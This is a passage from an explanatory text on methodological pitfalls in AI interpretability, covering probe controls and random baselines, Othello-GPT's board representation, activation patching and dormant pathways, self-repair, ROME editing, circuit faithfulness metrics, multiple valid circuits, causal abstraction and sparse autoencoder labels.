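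Researchers still use control tasks, and the better tasks target a specific shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

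### A probe on a random BERT

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe predicted part of speech from this network with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.3 points lower than from ELMo's trained second layer. A probe can therefore score highly on a layer even when the layer's training contributed little to the score.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal demonstration with a BERT whose weights are all random. It passes 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network, averages the activations over each sentence, and looks for sentiment in two ways. Correlating the main directions of variation in each layer with the positive or negative label gives scattered correlations with *p* < 0.05. A simple probe trained to predict the label does better than chance.

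The correlations arise by chance, as in the original salmon study, and a multiple-comparison correction should remove them. But the correction only deals with chance results, and a probe on a random network can beat chance by finding real information. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so sentences that contain "dreadful" still get different activations from sentences that contain "delightful". The probe has found real sentiment information, but it would be a mistake to credit this to something BERT had learned, and only a comparison with random networks exposes that mistake.

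*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison on a larger scale, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, except on part of speech, where only the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors at the input and survives a pass through random layers.

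A third test, on the language model Pythia-160M, kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors and, by the end of the network, did clearly better than the random layers. So the model does learn something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

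### Information the task does not need

Even information that a model learned in training may be irrelevant to its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model decide. They also trained the same kind of model on an equally large sample of ordinary sentence pairs, then probed both models for tense, where guessing would score 50%. For one recurrent model, the probe's accuracy was 82.79% after past-tense training and 82.93% after ordinary training.

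Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and almost equal. The automatic sorting of sentences by tense agreed with an established set of labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake.

Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem by using an artificial task. They trained models to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with smaller activation vectors encoded it less, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't need.

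### Removing a property and measuring the effect

If a model uses a property, removing it should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT's word predictions. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Deleting any directions damages the model, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions.

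BERT's final layer originally gave the right word about 94% of the time, since the word itself was visible in the input. The table shows, in per cent, how well a probe read each property and how often BERT still predicted the right word after each kind of removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
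| Part of speech, detailed | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing detailed part of speech hurt it severely, far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags again and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to 92.68%, so the tags could make up for most of the loss. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much damage removing the property did.

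The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. Removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as destructive. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training, BERT predicted exactly 4.67% of the words correctly after either removal, which by the paper's own rule is no evidence that it uses grammatical relations.

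The phrase results also apply only to the final layer. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, so BERT may no longer use them by the final layer. Coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes read it accurately only in the last layers. The layer where a probe reads a property best is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses it.

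The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the property. It may also remove properties that correlate with the target. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduces the overall pattern and proposes two techniques meant to remove the target more precisely.

### Othello and the wrong labels

Ravichander and colleagues remarked that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one, but a well-known case from the board game Othello shows how a negative result can mislead. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random games. In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training data included neither the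 rules nor a picture of the board, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on a randomised network. The lowest error rate for multilayer probes was 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the randomised network. The researchers then changed activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board and that its predictions depended on it.

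Neel Nanda suspected that the multilayer probe was computing the colours from something simpler. He noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. Players alternate moves in Othello-GPT's games, and the model predicts the moves of both, so it might record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black.

Arithmetic shows why a linear probe for colour would fail in this case. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign, so black discs give the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets average to (0, 0). Any weighted sum of *m* and *t* therefore has the same average for black and white discs, and cannot always be higher for one colour. A multilayer probe can check whether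 the signs match. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda guesses that Li and colleagues' probe did this.

The full study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), changed only the labels. When linear probes were trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could also edit the board. This reduced the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves, judged against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated method. Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had originally thought the representation was truly nonlinear, according to Nanda.

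The correction did not change the main finding that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Li and colleagues. It overturned the inference that the representation must be nonlinear because a linear probe had failed. The probe's failure correctly showed that *black* and *white* were not linearly readable, but the researchers had chosen those categories. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A failed probe is evidence only about the labels it was trained on, and the same facts may be easy to read when described another way.

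Later work supports the new labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how much of the board one can predict from where discs were placed, ignoring flips. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its 75% score was not evidence that the model tracked colour changes. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that the same labels work for models trained on variants of the game. The October 2026 text *Agentic Large Language Models* includes the correction in its account of this research.

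From about the middle of the game, however, Othello-GPT often had the legal moves right before the layer where probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits contribute, some of which don't need the complete board.

### When readable information is enough

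Some uses of probes require no claim about what the model uses. If a company wants to flag answers that a chatbot has probably made up, a probe that does this accurately on new conversations is useful even if the chatbot never uses the information the probe reads. Low selectivity isn't a problem either, because it doesn't matter whether the chatbot or the probe computes the distinction between made-up answers and others. A comparison with a random network is still useful, because if a probe does equally well there, the company could probably replace it with a classifier that reads the text, without access to the activations.

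Ravichander and colleagues similarly argue only against using probes to find out what a model relies on. They accept probes for learning what information its sentence vectors offer another system. Nanda, who describes himself as sceptical of such methods by default, found linear probing "surprisingly legit" in Othello-GPT. His probe, trained on layer 6, found directions that also worked for editing the model's representation of the board at layer 4.

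A monitor can still fail if it has learned a correlate of what it is meant to detect, such as the length of an answer. The company can check for this by testing the monitor on conversations like those it will meet in use. The company needs different evidence to claim that the chatbot "knew" the answer was false and gave it anyway, because that is a claim about how the chatbot produced the answer. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) names correlation mistaken for causation as the typical pitfall of probing and recommends following a probe with an intervention on the model.

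## Treating an intervention's effect as proof of a mechanism

A probe shows what information an activation contains, and an intervention can show whether changing that activation changes the answer. Researchers often conclude from a successful intervention that the component they changed stores the fact, represents the concept or carries out the step, but the output can change for other reasons. It's also a mistake to conclude that a component has no role because changing it had no effect.

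### What a patching score measures

Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with those from another run. It is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing or resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher can run it on the Colosseum sentence, replace one layer's activation with the one from the Eiffel Tower sentence, and check whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

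Researchers often report the result as a fraction:

patching score = (*m*(patched) − *m*(base)) / (*m*(source) − *m*(base)).

Here *m* is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "Paris". The patch copies an activation from the source run into the base run. A score of 0 means the patch left *m* unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved *m* all the way to its value in the source run.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this score for causal tracing, where the base run uses the same sentence with random noise added to the vectors for its subject. In one example, the probability that a model names Seattle as the city of the Space Needle falls from 0.923 to 0.001 when the noise is added. If restoring one layer's activation raised the probability to 0.462, the score would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5.

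Ablation aims to remove a component's contribution. A researcher can replace the component's activation with zeros (zero ablation), with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or with its value on another input (resample ablation, a form of patching).

A high patching score shows that inserting this value at this location was enough to change the output in this run. The patched component may not perform the computation being studied. For example, the model's next word depends only on the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, so patching that vector always gives a score of 1, but this doesn't show that the model looks up landmarks there.

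### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Patching a whole layer replaces everything in it, so researchers who are looking for a single feature patch one direction instead. If *v* is a unit vector and *p* is the length of an activation's projection onto it, the patched activation is

*h*(patched) = *h*(base) + (*p*(source) − *p*(base))·*v*.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a layer might have two coordinates, *a* and *b*. *a* is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Changing *b* would change the output, but *b* is 0 on every ordinary input. The base run has the activation (−1, 0) and the source run has (1, 0).

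Patching *a* gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. Patching *b* replaces 0 with 0, and patching both coordinates gives (1, 0) again. Patching along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, does change the output. The two runs' projections onto the diagonal are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The output changes because *b* is now 1, even though the two runs differed only in *a*. No ordinary input produces the activation (0, 1).

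In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, an input *x* produces the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The second coordinate is normally 0, so the output equals *x* and comes entirely from the third. Patching along the diagonal of the first two coordinates, from *x* = 1 into *x* = −1, gives (0, 1, −1) and an output of 1. Patching the third coordinate also gives an output of 1, so a researcher can't tell from the output which of the two directions the network uses.

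#### The test on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI). Given a prompt such as "When Anna and Paul reached the station, Paul handed the tickets to", the model should continue with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier described a circuit for this task. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

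Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the desired change in output. They searched for the position signal in the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on sentences with new names and templates. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. A patch that removes 100% of this difference makes the two scores equal, and one that removes more gives the repeated name the higher score.

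| What was patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that cannot affect the output. The MLP converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect later in the model. If the direction works as the researcher thinks, removing the disconnected part should not change the intervention's effect, but in the MLP most of the effect disappeared. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything, so the team removed the part that does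 not affect three name mover heads, and the effect hardly changed.

Replacing all the MLP's activations slightly helped the model give the right name, while replacing them along one direction did the opposite. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. So DAS can succeed in an MLP that has learned nothing about names.

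### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard Makelov et al.'s results as facts about how networks distribute information, which a good method should find.

Wu and colleagues argued that removing the disconnected part can make even a correct direction look wrong. In the toy network, the third coordinate is the direction everyone accepts. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, compared with 5 along the full direction.

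That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1, which they expected to make the problem worse. But patching along the rescaled vector gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the correct direction passes the test. The diagonal also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same rescaled vector. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, which is a problem for the example but not for the GPT-2 results.

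Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the GPT-2 effect is harder to dismiss. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. They reproduced this result and interpret it as a failure to find anything, and they report about 85% for DAS in their work on another model. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. However, GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads contribute to the answer in this circuit, and three components with such an effect would be enough to flip it.

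The two sides can describe the same arithmetic differently. In the two-coordinate example, *b* equals half of (*a* + *b*) minus half of (*a* − *b*). When *b* is 0, the two terms cancel, and patching along the diagonal changes only one of them. One could therefore describe the layer as containing two copies of the concept that normally cancel, rather than a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues describe the toy network this way, as computing *x* − *x* + *x*. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent for the toy network. But they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating layers contains a perfectly cancelling pair, and the result with random weights supports them.

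If the aim is to control the model, a direction that works is useful whatever pathway it uses. But the claim that GPT-2 represents name position in the layer-8 MLP is about ordinary runs, and the patch created an activation that ordinary runs don't produce. To support that claim, a researcher should also patch the whole component and show that the direction's effect doesn't depend on a part of the direction that later layers ignore.

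### When a patch changes nothing

If a patch leaves the output unchanged, the patched activation may still contain the relevant information, because another component may contain a copy. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, states that in this case "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere", but that is only one possibility.

In the two-node network from the introduction, the output is *A* OR *B*. When both nodes are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. If the output is instead *A* AND *B*, the same ablations change the output, but patching a 1 into either node when both are 0 does not. The result depends on which run receives the patch, so a researcher who patches in only one direction can miss a component that the output depends on.

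Patching pairs of components would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much researchers miss when they patch only one site at a time. In an idealised class of cubic functions, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions when two sites interact and 71.4% when five do. These figures describe a mathematical class of possible interactions, not the share of what happens in real models that researchers have missed.

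#### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate when a researcher removes a component. Wang and colleagues saw this in the IOI circuit, where "backup" heads took over some of the copying after they ablated the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the phenomenon on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined a head's direct effect as the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components, and measured

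self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text removes that effect. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the original logit was 5 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, the other contributions add up to 4.5. A divisor about 2% smaller raises this to 4.59, so the measured drop in the logit is 0.41 instead of 0.5.

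Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at around 30% on average, measured on the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects. They describe it in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect, and they warn against treating it as precise.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the neuron has stopped cancelling the head's output, but an observer might think the model had repaired the damage. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but they came to suspect that many cases were side effects of putting the model in an unnatural state.

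Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. On average it was incomplete, which is reassuring for research on circuits because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and a researcher will still find them if ablation understates their effects. Near the cut-off, a researcher may leave out a component whose loss later layers repair well and include a less important one. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed during an ablation and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most.

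### Finding a fact and editing it

Kevin Meng and colleagues motivated ROME in 2022 by reasoning that if causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. ROME replaces one fact with another by making a small change to the weights of a single MLP layer. Many other researchers have used successful edits as evidence that they had found where a fact is stored.

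Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they computed a tracing score at several layers and used ROME to edit the fact at the same layers. They measured editing success as the increase in the probability of the new, false answer, divided by the maximum possible increase. The correlation between tracing score and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

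They also fitted regressions to predict editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. Knowing where tracing located a particular fact was therefore almost useless for deciding where to edit it.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. This weakens the result for ROME, but it doesn't fully explain why tracing predicted so little. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to predict, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

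Tracing helped most when the editing task resembled it, with the same noise added to the subject and the model trained to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for why edits succeed in so many places. They showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every editing score fell below 0.001. This suggests that an edit can work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Wu and colleagues criticised a different experiment on facts by Makelov and colleagues, in which each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work for others. That criticism doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME.

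Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies where representations carry factual information during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights will alter the model's output. The best layer to edit need not be the one that carries the fact. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the model's answer, which is weak evidence that the fact was there.

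### How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's score

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. One common score, which they call faithfulness, is

100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model).

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the score depended heavily on how it was measured. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole components, although they specified their circuit as a set of connections between components at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions instead, the median score was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and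 ablating at every position gave lower scores still.

A circuit that scores above 100% favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which means the researcher has left out components that push the other way. Such a score doesn't show that the circuit is especially good. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including components, the scores slowly approached 100%, though not steadily.

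The choice of ablation can also change which task a circuit is tested on. Mean ablation over IOI sentences removes the information that varies between them, such as which name comes first, but preserves what they share, including that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation removes both. A circuit that passes under mean ablation may therefore lack the parts that make the model produce a name at all. Researchers who accept a software library's default ablation make this choice without noticing.

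Miller and colleagues confirmed this with tiny transformers that had been compiled from code, so their algorithms were known. In one, a connection supplied only the position of each word, which never changed between inputs. Zero ablation destroyed this information, so the connection counted as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaced it with an identical copy, so the connection could be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on such models. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

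The claim "this circuit is 87% faithful" is incomplete without the ablation method, the output measure and the set of prompts. Miller and colleagues accept that there is often no single correct choice of these, but some choices are inconsistent with the claim being tested. For example, a researcher who defines a circuit by its connections should ablate connections.

### Effects that hold only on average

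A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers average it. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, so faithfulness is 100% even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%.

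Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Averages can also hide that a component matters for only one kind of prompt. If ablating it lowers the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and doesn't change it on the rest, the average effect is 1, and a researcher could easily conclude that the component is involved in the task. The blog post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real case from IOI. A sparse autoencoder feature seemed important over the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it was involved only when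 the repeated name came first.

The post gives a second example from steering. As researchers increased the strength of a steering direction, the average probability of the desired answer rose smoothly, but the probability fell for a significant fraction of individual examples. The author recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, but warns that trying many ways of dividing the data until one explains the variance would create a new statistical problem.

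If only half of the prompts respond to an intervention, the average effect still correctly describes the dataset. The error is to treat it as a description of how the model handles each prompt. Plotting the individual effects is often enough to catch this error.

### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Even if a circuit reproduces the model's answer on every prompt, other circuits may do the same. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

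Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Both descriptions match its activations. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". For each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, then swapped activations between runs and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

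The problem goes further here than in the two-node network, where forcing each node to 1 settled the question, because those matches had already passed an intervention test. A perfect match here guarantees only that swaps between ordinary runs, on the neurons assigned to the algorithm, have the predicted effects. It doesn't explain what the other neurons do. Researchers have had a similar dispute over which algorithm small networks learn for group operations.

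In these experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

This doesn't prove that a language model has thousands of equally good circuits for IOI. These networks were tiny, had far more capacity than their tasks required, and could receive only four different inputs apart from noise. A language model has to do many things with the same weights, which may rule out many alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge these differences, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

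Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. People who want an explanation only for prediction and control can accept several. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's teams ends once each side states what its explanation is for. That view is too generous to papers that report "the" circuit for a behaviour, because "the" implies that there is only one.

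### Matching a network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction is the theory behind DAS and similar methods. A researcher proposes an algorithm, maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and checks whether intervening on the network has the same effect as intervening on the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. DAS uses a rotation as the map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

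*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there are no limits on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The proof's assumptions are fairly weak, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation, calculate what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and supply an activation that leads to that output. In that case, a researcher who treats the match as proof of the network's mechanism is crediting the network with computation done by the map.

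In experiments, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object identification (IOI) task using Pythia language models with random weights. These models could not do the task. The smallest trained models couldn't either, yet they also matched the algorithm. A perfect score therefore fails the randomised-network test, because an untrained model can also reach it.

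As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. So accuracy alone is uninformative, but the accuracy a simple map can reach may still show something about what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang had made a similar point about probes, since a powerful classifier can learn the task itself.

Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed. But this restriction assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. When a linear map fails, researchers can't tell whether the network doesn't implement the algorithm or represents the variables in another way. A nonlinear map may succeed because of computation in the map itself rather than in the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simplicity and accuracy in these maps.

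*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the linear restriction. It treats which maps to allow as part of what it means for a system to implement a computation. It also notes that researchers had found nonlinear representations in small networks but knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. That makes linear maps a reasonable starting point, though people who search mainly with linear tools are less likely to find a counterexample.

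*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. In one task, such a map could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too inflexible to recover meaningful representations in some tasks. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers then check whether the pathway they found is one of these imitations.

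## Treating sparse autoencoder features as the model's own concepts

Polysemantic neurons left researchers without an obvious unit to label. If superposition is the cause, rotating the axes cannot separate the features, but a list of many more directions than dimensions might. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list from a model's activations, and researchers then label its entries much as they labeled neurons. The entries are usually easier to label than neurons, which is real progress. But treating the labels as a list of the concepts the model itself uses is a further step, and SAE training does not guarantee that the labels match those concepts.

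### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*), *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*. The function σ, such as ReLU, sets negative or small values to zero. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent. It has an activation *f*ᵢ, which varies with the input, and a fixed direction, column *i* of *D*. Many papers also call latents "features", the word they use for properties that the model represents, and so assume that latents correspond to such properties, which they would need to show.

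In the original design, training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*, that grows with the total activation of the latents. Pairing tiny activations with very long directions would keep the penalty low, so developers often fix the length of every direction at 1. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. TopK keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per input across a batch. One dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 latents active at a time.

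Researchers hoped that if an activation is a sum of a few features, its sparsest accurate description would use those features, and each latent would be monosemantic. However, neither term in the loss refers to concepts or to how later layers use the activation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions needed to treat latents as the model's own concepts: that the dictionary has recovered the directions the model uses, that these directions can't be broken down further, that each stands for one concept, and that none that matter are missing. They audited ten interpretability papers, and the three on SAEs or closely related methods all used measures such as monosemanticity to support causal claims without separately stating these assumptions. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it, but other researchers have tested the assumptions.

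### Labels that don't fit

Researchers usually name a latent by having a language model describe the texts that activate it, often only those that activate it most. The same method failed for neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent in Gemma-2-9B that was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but separated Italian items from others almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, was 0.989.

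Another latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent was more active on "living room" than on its translation into any other language they tried, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. This latent is therefore not a concept of living rooms that works across languages, though the model may well have one.

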